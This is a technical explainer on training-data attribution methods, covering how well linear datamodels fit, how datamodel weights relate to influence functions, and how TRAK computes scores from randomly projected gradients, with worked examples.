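Here $B_j$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms with j examples. As the subsets drift apart, the interactions fade faster than the single-example effects. Since the interactions contribute at most $\rho^2 B_{\ge2}$ to h(ρ), and everything else contributes at most $B_0 + B_1$, a little algebra gives

$$\frac{B_{\ge2}}{h(1)} \le \frac{1-h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}$$

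The left side is the normalised residual, the squared error of the best linear fit divided by the average squared output. If swapping many of the training examples barely changes the output, h(ρ) is close to h(1), so the normalised residual must be small.

Saunshi and colleagues think we should expect this when the training set is large. If we draw the shared examples first, then complete the set in two different ways with random examples from the rest, the networks trained on the two sets should behave much the same on a test image, given enough data.

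Stability explains less about the linear fit than this reasonable intuition suggests. Saunshi and colleagues point out that an output that never changes is perfectly stable, and a constant counts as a linear function. An output that is exactly linear but averages zero has h(ρ)/h(1) = ρ, so the bound on its normalised residual is 1/(1 + ρ), which is never below a half even though the true residual is zero. In the two-example case with ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.18 and the true value is 0.002. The bound becomes small only when the average output is large compared with its variation across subsets, and then a constant predictor would also score well.

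Subtracting the average output first removes this problem. Let $\tilde h(\rho)$ be the noise stability of the centred output, divided by its variance. The same algebra shows that the linear fit leaves at most a fraction $(\rho-\tilde h(\rho))/(\rho(1-\rho))$ of the variance unexplained. In the two-example case, this bound equals the true unexplained share, 0.9%. A good linear fit now requires $\tilde h(\rho)$ to be close to ρ, which no general law guarantees.

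A more modest reason to expect near-linearity is that random subsets of a large training set don't vary much. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a random half contains about 2,500 of them, give or take 35, or 1.4%. If the margin on a test image depends smoothly on how many images of its class the network saw, the relationship will be almost linear over such a short range. The choice of output probably helps too. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the margin behaves more linearly than the probability because it keeps growing after the probability has levelled off near 1. None of this applies to very small groups, though. If a prediction depends on two particular images, random halves may contain neither, one or both, so the number included varies over its whole range.

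### Estimating the error without a datamodel

The expansion of h(ρ) also gives a way to estimate the error itself, which is the method that Karchmer and colleagues build into their protocol for checking scores. The value h(0) is $B_0$, the slope at zero is $B_1$, and h(1) is the total. So

$$B_{\ge2} = h(1) - h(0) - h'(0)$$

Saunshi and colleagues estimate h at a few values of ρ, fit a quadratic curve with no negative coefficients, and read off the constant and the slope. The number of networks this method needs doesn't depend on n, whereas ordinary linear regression could need a number proportional to n to reach the same accuracy.

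They tried the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test examples. They drew random subsets of 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000 training images, and networks trained on these subsets reached about 71% accuracy. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on every subset to average out variation between seeds, for a total of 36,000 networks. Two subsets with ρ = 0.1 share about 2,750 images, only 250 more than unrelated subsets do. The method needs many pairs because it has to detect a small change in the average product.

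Almost half of the test examples had an estimated normalised residual below 0.1. The fit was best for images that the networks got confidently right or confidently wrong, and worst for those near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. Replacing the quadratic with a cubic made little difference to the estimates. Using the pairs with ρ = 0.05 and 0.1 instead of 0.1 and 0.2 changed them more. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.8, so some noise remains.

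These residuals are easy to misread because the denominator, h(1), includes the square of the average margin. Suppose an image has an average margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 across subsets. Predicting 3 every time gives a normalised residual of 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, so a datamodel with a residual just below 0.1 could explain almost none of the variation between subsets. The denominator may also account for much of the pattern near the decision boundary. When the average margin is close to zero, the denominator is little more than the variance, so the same squared error produces a larger normalised residual. Saunshi and colleagues leave the pattern for future work.

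Seed noise could push the estimates the other way. An average of ten runs still has a tenth of the seed variance, and if h(1) is computed by squaring these averages, the remaining noise is counted in the residual as if it were interaction. The test is consistent with a good linear fit for many images, but the correlations that Ilyas and colleagues measured for individual images are more direct evidence, since predicting a constant would not raise them.

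A linear function does not fit every task well. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers to do three additions in a row, using their 24 groups of training data. Some groups covered the same step and could replace one another, while others covered different steps and were useful only together. On new subsets, the linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.687 after 512 retrainings and 0.669 after 1,024. Doubling the number of retrainings barely reduced the error, so most of it must come from the linear form. A surrogate with interaction terms had an error of about 0.07.

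Heidari and colleagues built that task to contain strong interactions. They also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, which is closer to ordinary practice, and the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on held-out subsets. Even in CIFAR-10, *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports interactions that a linear fit can't capture, with redundancy between very similar training images and synergy between images of different classes.

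### Datamodel weights and influence functions

Influence functions also give each training example a number, but they work near the full training set, while a datamodel averages over subsets containing a fraction α of it. Ilyas and colleagues relate the two by giving each of the n training examples its own inclusion probability and treating the expected output as a function of these probabilities. The datamodel weights are approximately the slopes of this function with respect to each probability when all of them equal α, and the leave-one-out effects are the slopes when all of them equal 1.

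In the two-example case, the slope in the direction of a is 2 plus half the probability of b, which gives 2.25 at α = 0.5 and 2.5 at the full set. A datamodel is therefore a local linear approximation around α, so fitting at another α gives different weights. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is also local. An arbitrary function could behave very differently at α = 0.5 and α = 0.6, and they know of no theorem that rules this out for networks, although they doubt that a trained network changes much when the training set grows by 20%.

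Influence functions involve one further change, because they vary an example's weight in the training loss rather than its probability of being included. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, work out the relation to datamodel weights. They study whole training tasks, but a task can be a single example. Let F(s) be the output when example i has weight $s_i$ in the training loss, so that the full training set has every weight equal to 1. The influence function is the gradient of F at that point. Let $H_{ij}$ be the second derivatives of F there. For two different examples, $H_{ij}$ measures how much the effect of one grows with the weight of the other. (This is a different table from the Hessian of the training loss, which has a row for each model parameter.)

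Zhang and colleagues replace F with its second-order approximation and solve the regression. The coefficients come out as

$$w \approx \nabla F - (1-\alpha)H\mathbf{1} + \frac{1-2\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{diag}(H)$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. It is easier to interpret one example at a time, with the terms regrouped:

$$w_i \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i} - \frac{1}{2}H_{ii} - (1-\alpha)\sum_{j\ne i}H_{ij}$$

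The influence function measures the effect of an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. Subtracting half of $H_{ii}$ corrects it for removing the example entirely, which approximates the leave-one-out effect. The sum then corrects for the other examples, a fraction 1 − α of which is missing from a typical subset. If 1 + 2a + b + 0.5ab also holds for fractional weights, the influence of a at the full set is 2.5, $H_{aa}$ is 0 and $H_{ab}$ is 0.5. The correction is (1 − α)$H_{ab}$ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and subtracting it from 2.5 gives exactly the datamodel weight of 2.25.

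The result rests on several assumptions:

- Examples enter the subsets independently, and the outputs contain no seed noise.
- The output is a smooth function of the example weights, with small third derivatives. The error from ignoring them can be as large as a constant times n^(3/2)/α times their size, and n^(3/2) is about 11 million for CIFAR-10.
- The regression has enough networks. Its sampling error shrinks like the square root of n/m, so m has to be large compared with n.
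- For datamodel weights and influence functions to agree, the second derivatives must be close to zero as well.

Derivatives tend to shrink as a training set grows, since each example then affects the result less, so the factor of 11 million doesn't make the bound useless. But one has to measure whether the derivatives are small enough for a given network.

Zhang and colleagues compared the linear surrogate and influence functions with leave-one-out retraining on a simple binary classification problem where the first-order approximation holds. The Pearson correlation with retraining was 0.98 for the surrogate and 0.97 for influence functions. The correlation between the surrogate and influence functions was 0.96.

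On harder problems, linear surrogates scored higher than influence functions. For a small transformer learning addition modulo 97, influence functions had an LDS of 0.03 and linear surrogates 0.18. For a quadratic formula modulo 97, the scores were 0.01 and 0.44. Part of the gap may come from the approximate inverse Hessian used in the influence functions, rather than from second-order terms.

Another of their experiments links the quality of the linear fit to how the network trains, which a black-box analysis can't do. They trained a two-layer transformer on the quadratic task and tested linear surrogates on subsets with 90% of the data. Under ordinary gradient descent, the curvature of the training loss kept rising and the surrogate's LDS eventually fell to 0.01. The LDS stayed roughly steady under two training methods that hold the curvature down. This suggests that linear datamodels work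 best for networks that settle in flat regions of the loss, although the evidence comes from one small model on one task. Zhang and colleagues address such failures with a nonlinear kernel surrogate.

### Why a good average fit is not enough

$B_{\ge2}$ is an average over random subsets, so it can be small even when errors are large on subsets that someone chooses deliberately. If a subset comes up with probability q, a datamodel with mean squared error R can be wrong about it by as much as $\sqrt{R/q}$. With 50,000 training images, q is so small that this bound is too large to be useful.

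The earlier case of a photograph with ten near-duplicates shows how a linear datamodel can fit well overall and still badly mispredict the effect of a particular removal. Suppose the ten add 5 to the photograph's margin if at least one of them is present and subtract 5 if all are missing, while the rest of the training set contributes linearly, with a variance of 4. At α = 0.5, so few subsets lack all ten that the best linear datamodel leaves only 2.4% of the variance unexplained. Adding one duplicate changes the margin by 10 if the other nine are absent, which happens once in 512 subsets, so each duplicate gets a weight of about 0.02. The datamodel therefore predicts that removing all ten from the full training set will lower the margin by 0.2, whereas the true drop is 10.

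Saunshi and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between a group's average effect and the sum of its members' effects. This gap can grow exponentially with group size. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen images from CIFAR-10 and FMoW, the predicted and actual drops still agreed well. The fit on random subsets could have been just as good without this agreement, so the agreement is a separate finding about those networks and images.

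## How does TRAK compute attribution scores from projected gradients?

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) replaces a trained network with a logistic regression that behaves like it near the trained parameters. Statisticians have been able to estimate leave-one-out effects in logistic regression accurately and with little computation since 1981, so TRAK does not need to retrain the network on thousands of subsets. The regression has one feature for every parameter of the network, often millions of them, so TRAK compresses the features with a random projection before estimating these effects.

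Here, $p$ is the number of parameters in the network, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of training example $i$.

### The Newton estimate

Logistic regression is a classifier whose log-odds are a weighted sum of features. Let $f_i = \theta^\top x_i + b_i$ be the log-odds of the correct class for training example i, where $x_i$ is its list of features, θ the parameters and $b_i$ a fixed offset. (With two classes, this formula requires flipping the signs of the features and offsets of all the examples in one class.) The correct-class probability is then $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-f_i})$, and training minimises the sum of the losses $\log(1+e^{-f_i})$.

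When $f_i$ rises, the loss on example i falls at the rate $1-p_i$. The example therefore pulls the parameters in the direction $x_i$ with strength $1-p_i$, which is large if the model gets the example wrong and close to zero if the model is confidently right. The curvature of the loss in $f_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the Hessian of the total loss is

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top = X^\top R X$$

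where X has one row of features per example and R is a diagonal matrix of the numbers $p_i(1-p_i)$.

At the trained parameters θ*, all the pulls cancel. Removing example i upsets the balance by $(1-p_i)x_i$, and the parameters have to move until the remaining pulls cancel again. Newton's method estimates the distance by dividing the imbalance by the curvature. Repeating the step would lead to the exact answer, but a single step is usually close:

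$$\theta^* - \theta^*_{-i} \approx H_{-i}^{-1}\,x_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $H_{-i}$ is the Hessian without example i. Inverting a separate matrix for every example would be slow, but $H_{-i}$ differs from H by just one term, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives its inverse from $H^{-1}$. Multiplying by the target's features x turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the target's log-odds:

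$$f(S)-f(S\text{ without }z_i)\;\approx\;\frac{x^\top H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i),\qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

The number $h_i$ is the example's leverage, which is the share of the curvature in its own direction that comes from the example itself. Park and colleagues take this estimate from Pregibon's 1981 paper on diagnostics for logistic regression.

The formula can be checked on a coin model with one parameter, the log-odds of heads, trained on eight heads and two tails. The fitted probability of heads is 0.8, so the log-odds are log 4, or 1.386. The Hessian is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, and each example has a leverage of 0.1. For one of the heads, the formula gives (0.2/1.6)/0.9 = 0.139, and removing it actually lowers the log-odds by log 4 − log 3.5 = 0.134. For one of the tails, the formula gives −(0.8/1.6)/0.9 = −0.56, and removing it actually raises the log-odds by 0.69. The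 estimate is less accurate for the tails, but it correctly shows that each has much more influence than a head, because the fitted probability of tails is only 0.2.

### Turning a network into a logistic regression

The log-odds of a neural network are not a weighted sum of anything simple. TRAK approximates them by a first-order expansion around the trained parameters:

$$\hat f(z;\theta) = f(z;\theta^*) + g(z)^\top(\theta-\theta^*) = g(z)^\top\theta + \big[f(z;\theta^*) - g(z)^\top\theta^*\big]$$

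where g(z) is the gradient of the network's output on example z at θ*. The right-hand side is a logistic regression with features g(z), and the square bracket is its offset. The pixels no longer appear. The regression describes a photograph by how much its log-odds would change if each parameter of the network increased slightly.

TRAK doesn't need to compute the offsets, because they enter the Newton formula only through the probabilities $p_i$. The expansion is exact at θ*, so these are the network's own probabilities. The gradient of the loss at θ* is also the same for the network and the linearised model. If that gradient is zero, θ* also minimises the linearised model's loss, because that loss is convex. This is only roughly true in practice, since training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero and often includes a penalty on large parameters.

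Using gradients as features comes from work on the neural tangent kernel. A kernel measures the similarity of two examples, and kernel methods make predictions from a target's similarity to each training example. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of two examples' gradients, $g(z)^\top g(z')$. Theorists first studied it for infinitely wide networks, and the version computed from an actual network is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The "after" in TRAK's name means that the gradients are taken after the network is trained, not at its random starting point.

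The kernel has a direct meaning. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the target's log-odds rise at the rate

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,g(z)^\top g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for training example i. Each term is one example's push on the target at that moment. But a momentary push isn't the same as an effect on the finished model, because other examples can push the parameters back or would have pushed them the same way anyway. The inverse Hessian accounts for those reactions.

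### One regression for many classes

With two classes, the log-odds of the correct class are a raw output of the network. With c classes, one could treat every pair of classes as a separate two-class problem, but ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, would need about a million of them. Park and colleagues avoid this by always using the log-odds of the correct class against all the others together:

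$$f_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Since $e^{-f_i} = (1-p_i)/p_i$, the usual loss for classifiers becomes

$$-\log p_i = \log\!\Big(1+\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\Big) = \log(1+e^{-f_i})$$

When written in terms of the correct class's log-odds, the cross-entropy loss is exactly the logistic regression loss, so one regression is enough for any number of classes. The target example also needs a label, because its log-odds are computed for a particular class.

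The reduction rewrites the loss without changing its value, but linearising afterwards is an approximation, even for very simple models. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) work out the gradient for a classifier whose logits are linear in its parameters. With more than two classes, the log-odds of the correct class are still nonlinear in the parameters, because they depend on the other classes' logits through a sum of exponentials.

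Computing $p_i/(1-p_i)$ directly in code is risky because $1-p_i$ can round to zero when the network is confident. The TRAK software library instead takes the correct class's logit and subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, which equals $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$. This value can be lower than the margin that Ilyas and colleagues used, but by at most log(c − 1) for c classes, or about 2.2 for ten classes.

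TRAK linearises the log-odds as a compromise between two alternatives. The linear expansion approximates the complicated map from parameters to log-odds, and the formula for logistic regression accounts for the known curve from log-odds to loss. Using the loss itself as the output would be simpler, and the derivation would still work, but Park and colleagues argue against it because the loss is a highly nonlinear function of the parameters. At the opposite extreme, one could linearise nothing and let the Newton step account for all the curvature, which amounts to an ordinary influence function with the full Hessian.

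### Compressing the gradients

The regression now has p features, which makes its gradients and Hessian too large to store. BERT, which Park and colleagues tested on QNLI, has about 110 million parameters, so the gradients for 50,000 training examples would fill about 22 terabytes, and the Hessian would have more than 10¹⁶ entries.

TRAK multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix P, which has p rows and k columns of independent draws from a normal distribution:

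$$\phi_i = P^\top g_i$$

Each of the k new features is a random mixture of all the gradient's entries. With k = 4,000, the value used for BERT, the compressed gradients take 0.8 gigabytes. Park and colleagues used k between 1,000 and 20,000 across their experiments.

Random projection can work because, by a theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, it approximately preserves the inner products between vectors, up to a constant factor. The typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of the vectors' lengths, or 1.6% of that product for k = 4,000. The equation for the target's log-odds under gradient descent depends on the gradients only through these inner products, so training on the compressed features should follow roughly the same course. Small errors can still grow in later steps, and Tong and colleagues show that a k far below p can make influential examples hard to distinguish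 from unrelated ones.

Compression also makes the matrix invertible. A sum of n terms of the form $g_i g_i^\top$, one per training example, has no inverse when the model has more parameters than training examples, as neural networks normally do. Once the gradients are projected to k dimensions, the matrix generally has an inverse as long as k is no larger than n. Most other methods make the matrix invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, called damping or a ridge term. TRAK's *API reference* lists a ridge term as an option, set to zero by default.

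### The score, and what it leaves out

Let Φ be the matrix with the n projected gradients as its rows, and φ(z) the projected gradient of the target. For a single trained model, TRAK's attribution score for example i is

$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

TRAK's formula omits two terms that appear in the Newton formula, the matrix R in the Hessian and the leverage in the denominator. Park and colleagues dropped them after testing each term on CIFAR-2, which contains only the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10.

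| Version of the formula | LDS on CIFAR-2 |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With leverage restored | 0.499 |
| With R restored | 0.403 |
| With both restored | 0.430 |
| TRAK without the factor $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
| TRAK without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Leverage matters little here because dividing every score by a similar number barely changes the ranking. The leverages of all the examples add up to the number of features, so their average is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, and the denominator is about 0.8 for a typical example.

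The result for R is more surprising, because in theory R should be included. Park and colleagues report the lower score but don't explain it. One possibility is that R makes the matrix depend on too few examples, which would make its inverse less stable. An example with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25 in the Hessian, while one with a probability of 0.99 gets about 0.01. In a network that fits most of its training data, a small minority of uncertain examples would therefore determine most of the matrix.

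Without R, the scores are no longer on the scale of the effects they estimate. For one of the heads in the coin example, TRAK's formula gives 0.2/10 = 0.02, although removing that head changes the log-odds by 0.134. The LDS can't detect this difference in scale. The scores have to be rescaled against some retrained models to estimate how far an output will move, and not just which examples move it most.

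### A worked example

Suppose a network has three training examples, A, B and C, with these projected gradients and correct-class probabilities. The target's projected gradient is (1, 0).

| Example | Gradient | Probability | Plain gradient product | Coefficient | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.067 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | −1/3 | −0.167 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.067 |

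The matrix of products and its inverse are

$$\Phi^\top\Phi = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the target's gradient by the inverse gives (2/3, −1/3). The dot product of this vector with each training gradient is the coefficient in the table, and multiplying that coefficient by one minus the probability gives the score. For B, the score is −1/3 × 0.5 = −0.167.

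Plain gradient products give A and C equal positive scores and B a score of zero, because B's gradient doesn't overlap with the target's. TRAK gives B a negative score, the largest of the three in magnitude, because B affects the target through C. Increasing either parameter raises C's log-odds. When B is in the training set, it increases the second parameter, so C has less effect on the first. The target depends only on the first parameter, so without B, that parameter and the target's log-odds would both be higher.

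Weighted by these coefficients, the training gradients add up to the target's gradient, since 2/3 of A minus 1/3 of B plus 1/3 of C is (1, 0). Of all the weights that do this, the coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, so similar examples share the credit. If ten identical training examples were the only ones with a certain gradient, each would get a coefficient of 1/10 for a target with that gradient, while plain dot products would give each full credit.

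A and C get the same score for different reasons. A matches the target better, but the network already assigns 90% probability to A's correct label, so A gets little weight. C matches less well but gets twice as much weight.

With only three examples, the dropped terms matter. The full Newton formula would give about 1.0 for A, −5.6 for B and 2.2 for C, so the signs stay the same but C scores well above A. The average leverage here is 2/3, far higher than in a real training set.

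The inverse matrix is also the main difference between TRAK and TracIn, which uses plain gradient products. The ablation on CIFAR-2 suggests that the matrix accounts for most of TRAK's accuracy.

### The same formula as an influence function

TRAK can also be derived without mentioning logistic regression, by starting from the influence function and choosing a particular approximation to the Hessian. For a network, the Hessian of the total training loss has two parts:

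$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i g_i^\top \;-\; \sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla^2 f_i$$

The first sum is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the log-odds. The second sum contains the curvature of the network, and linearising the network sets it to zero. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping only the first sum: it never has negative curvature, whereas the second can, and a matrix with both positive and negative curvature is poorly suited to inversion. The second sum is also small for examples that the network fits confidently, since $1-p_i$ is then close to zero.

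The gradient of the training example's loss is $-(1-p_i)g_i$, which cancels the minus sign in the influence function. With the Gauss–Newton matrix as the Hessian, the result is

$$g(z)^\top\Big(\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,g_j g_j^\top\Big)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i)$$

This is the Newton formula without the leverage term. Replacing the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ with 1 and projecting the gradients gives TRAK's score for one model.

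Several methods therefore differ mainly in how they handle the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) groups single-model TRAK with EK-FAC, which makes the matrix manageable by ignoring the connections between a network's layers. TRAK's projection mixes the gradients of all the layers, so it keeps those connections but loses a little precision throughout.

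*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) calls single-model TRAK equivalent to an influence function with the empirical Fisher matrix, which adds up products of loss gradients instead of output gradients. That is true only loosely. The matrices all have the form of a weighted sum of $g_i g_i^\top$, but the weights differ:

| Matrix | Weight of example i | At $p_i$ = 0.5 | At $p_i$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
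| Gauss–Newton | $p_i(1-p_i)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Empirical Fisher | $(1-p_i)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| TRAK | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They are proportional to one another only if every training example has the same probability. The choice of weights matters in practice, given how much the LDS fell on CIFAR-2 when Park and colleagues restored the Gauss–Newton weights.

### Projecting without storing the matrix

For a network with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, the random matrix P has about 300 billion entries and would take up more than a terabyte. One way around this is to generate P a few columns at a time and discard them after use. But the graphics processor still has to write every entry to its memory and read it back, which takes up most of its time.

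Park and colleagues wrote a projector that never stores P. A pseudo-random generator produces each entry when the multiplication uses it, and produces it again if a later step uses it. Memory traffic then consists almost entirely of reading gradients and writing results. The projector also splits each gradient into roughly 100 blocks, projects them in parallel and adds up the results. On their hardware, the projector was more than 200 times as fast as generating P in blocks of columns.

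The projection matrix has to be reproducible, because products between the target's gradient and the training gradients are meaningful only if all of them are projected with the same matrix. The TRAK library computes the random seed from a fixed number and the model's ID, so each model in an ensemble has its own matrix, which the library can recreate at any time. The matrix's entries can be drawn from a normal distribution or set to 1 or −1 with equal probability, which preserves products about as well.

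Later methods save memory by giving the projection matrix more structure. The gradient for one layer of a network is a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. *LoRIF* describes projecting the rows and columns separately with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, reducing the gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers this way takes 128,000 random entries, compared with about four billion for a single full matrix.

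### Soft-thresholding and the whole procedure

The raw scores give every training example some influence on every target, however small. Because datamodel weights are sparse, Park and colleagues treat small scores as noise and remove them by soft-thresholding. Like the LASSO's penalty, soft-thresholding moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.1, the scores 0.067, −0.167 and 0.067 become 0, −0.067 and 0.

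One can choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest LDS on a set of trained models. Park and colleagues instead chose how many scores should remain nonzero, used that number for all targets, and set λ separately for each target to match. For CIFAR-10, they picked the number by cross-validation on the models they had already trained for the scores, provided there were at least 20. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 scores because a class has about 1,300 training images on average. Thresholding didn't help on CIFAR-2 or QNLI, which each have only two classes. Park and colleagues suspect that predictions depend on fewer training examples when there are more classes.

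The full procedure is as follows.

1. Train M models, each on a random fraction α of the training set. Averaging over models reduces the noise from seeds.
2. For each model, go through all n training examples, including those outside the model's own subset. Compute the gradient of each example's log-odds, project it to k numbers, and record $1-p_i$.
3. Stack the projected gradients into Φ, compute $\Phi^\top\Phi$, invert it, and store the product $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$, which has n rows and k columns.
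4. For each target, compute and project the gradient of its log-odds with the same matrix P, and multiply the stored product by it. This gives one coefficient per training example.
5. Average the coefficients over the M models, average the values of $1-p_i$ separately, and multiply the two averages.
6. Apply soft-thresholding.

The second step requires a separate gradient for every example, whereas ordinary training code computes only the average over a batch. The first three steps don't involve the target, so they only have to run once. Each new target then requires one gradient and one matrix multiplication per model.

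### Other kinds of model

Applying TRAK to a new task requires an output function and the derivative of the training loss with respect to that output. The negative of this derivative replaces the weight $1-p_i$. The derivation works for any loss that is convex in the output. For example, if a network predicts a number and trains on half the squared error, the weight is the true value minus the prediction. The curvature of that loss is 1 for every example, so R is the identity matrix and omitting it changes nothing.

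CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, has no fixed classes. During training it receives a batch of image–caption pairs and computes a similarity $S_{ij}$ between image i and caption j. Its loss combines two classification problems: picking the right caption for each image, and picking the right image for each caption. Park and colleagues add the log-odds of the two correct answers:

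$$f_i = -\log\sum_{j\ne i}e^{S_{ij}-S_{ii}}\;-\;\log\sum_{j\ne i}e^{S_{ji}-S_{ii}}$$

The output is high when the image and its caption are more similar to each other than to anything else in the batch. Because it depends on the other pairs in the batch, the TRAK library simulates a batch by drawing 300 pairs at random from a stored collection. The library uses one minus the average of the two probabilities as the weight. This is an approximation, because CLIP's loss is a sum of two logistic losses and can't be written as a function of the summed log-odds alone.

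Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each prediction is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes. Park and colleagues applied TRAK to mT5, a language model they trained further to fill in missing names in sentences such as "___ is the capital of France". The output is the sum of the log-odds of the correct token at each missing position. If the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the output is 2.2 + 0 = 2.2. As with CLIP, the loss depends on each token's log-odds, not only on their sum, so the reduction to a single logistic regression is exact only when one token is missing.

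## What do the linear approximation and the random projection lose?

TRAK's linearisation, random projection and leave-one-out formula are approximations, and each can lose information. The usual justification for the projection is the 1984 Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, but the lemma doesn't cover what TRAK does with the projected gradients.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

A random projection multiplies n vectors of p entries each by the same random matrix, scaled by 1/√k, to produce vectors of k entries. For any error ε between 0 and 1, if k is at least a constant times log(n)/ε², then with high probability the distance between any two vectors changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The required k doesn't depend on p and grows only with the logarithm of n, so going from 50,000 training examples to 50 million raises it by a factor of only 1.6.

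Distances also determine inner products, because

$$g^\top g' = \tfrac12\big(\|g\|^2+\|g'\|^2-\|g-g'\|^2\big)$$

Park and colleagues rely on this in their argument about training on compressed gradients, where they also assume that each example's gradient keeps its final value throughout training.

Even for inner products, the lemma is weaker than it looks, because the error depends on the lengths of the two gradients and not on the angle between them. If the cosine of that angle is 0.01, the inner product is 1% of the product of the lengths, which is smaller than the typical error of 1.6% at k = 4,000.

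### Why the inverse matrix breaks the argument

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, raise a more basic objection. TRAK's score contains the inverse of a curvature matrix F, which TRAK builds by summing products of training gradients. For a training gradient g and a target gradient g′, the original and projected quantities are

$$g^\top F^{-1}g' \qquad\text{and}\qquad (P^\top g)^\top(P^\top F P)^{-1}(P^\top g')$$

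The projection changes F as well as the gradients. Inverting F gives most weight to the directions with the least curvature, which contribute little to the distances that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma preserves.

Suppose F has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and a gradient has entries 10 and 0.1 in those directions. Dropping the second entry lowers the gradient's squared length by only 0.01%, from 100.01 to 100. But it halves the gradient's score with itself, from 10²/100 + 0.1²/0.01 = 2 to 1.

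Hu and colleagues prove that, without regularisation, projection preserves the scores of all combinations of training gradients only if k is at least the rank of F, the number of independent directions in which F has any curvature. If k is smaller, some nonzero combination projects to zero. Its score with itself is positive before projection and zero afterwards, so the relative error cannot be kept below 100% for every combination. If k is at least the rank, a projection with normally distributed entries preserves all these scores exactly, with probability one.

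In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is usually close to n. Exact preservation on CIFAR-10 would therefore require a k of about 50,000, but Park and colleagues used a k of at most 20,000.

Reaching that k wouldn't necessarily make the scores more useful. If the n training gradients are linearly independent, the unprojected, unregularised score of one training example for another is exactly zero, so each example appears to affect only itself. A smaller k forces examples to share directions, so similar ones can have nonzero scores for each other. Faithful approximation of the unprojected scores therefore can't explain why TRAK works with small k.

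### The effective dimension

The requirement changes with a ridge term, λ, on the diagonal of F. (It has nothing to do with the λ in TRAK's soft-thresholding.) The eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … of F are its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. With a ridge term, the inverse weights each direction by 1/(μⱼ + λ) instead of 1/μⱼ. Directions with curvature far below λ all get a weight of about 1/λ, so errors in their curvature hardly matter. The effective dimension measures how many directions still do:

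$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}$$

A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above λ, and counts as one half if its curvature equals λ. For a rank-4 matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the contributions are as follows.

| Eigenvalue | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
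| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Effective dimension | 3.90 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

Hu and colleagues prove that a k of order $(d_\lambda+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every score between combinations of training gradients is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}\,\sqrt{g'^\top F^{-1}g'}$$

For some curvature matrices, a smaller k leads to errors of order ε with constant probability, so no better general rule exists for normally distributed projections.

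This bound can still be loose for individual scores, because it measures error relative to unregularised scores, which may be far larger than the regularised ones. For example, with 5,000 independent training gradients and an effective dimension of 100, the regularised score of an example with itself is on average 100/5,000 = 2% of the unregularised one. To guarantee an error below that 2%, k would have to be about 100/0.02² = 250,000, or 50 times the rank, before any constant factor.

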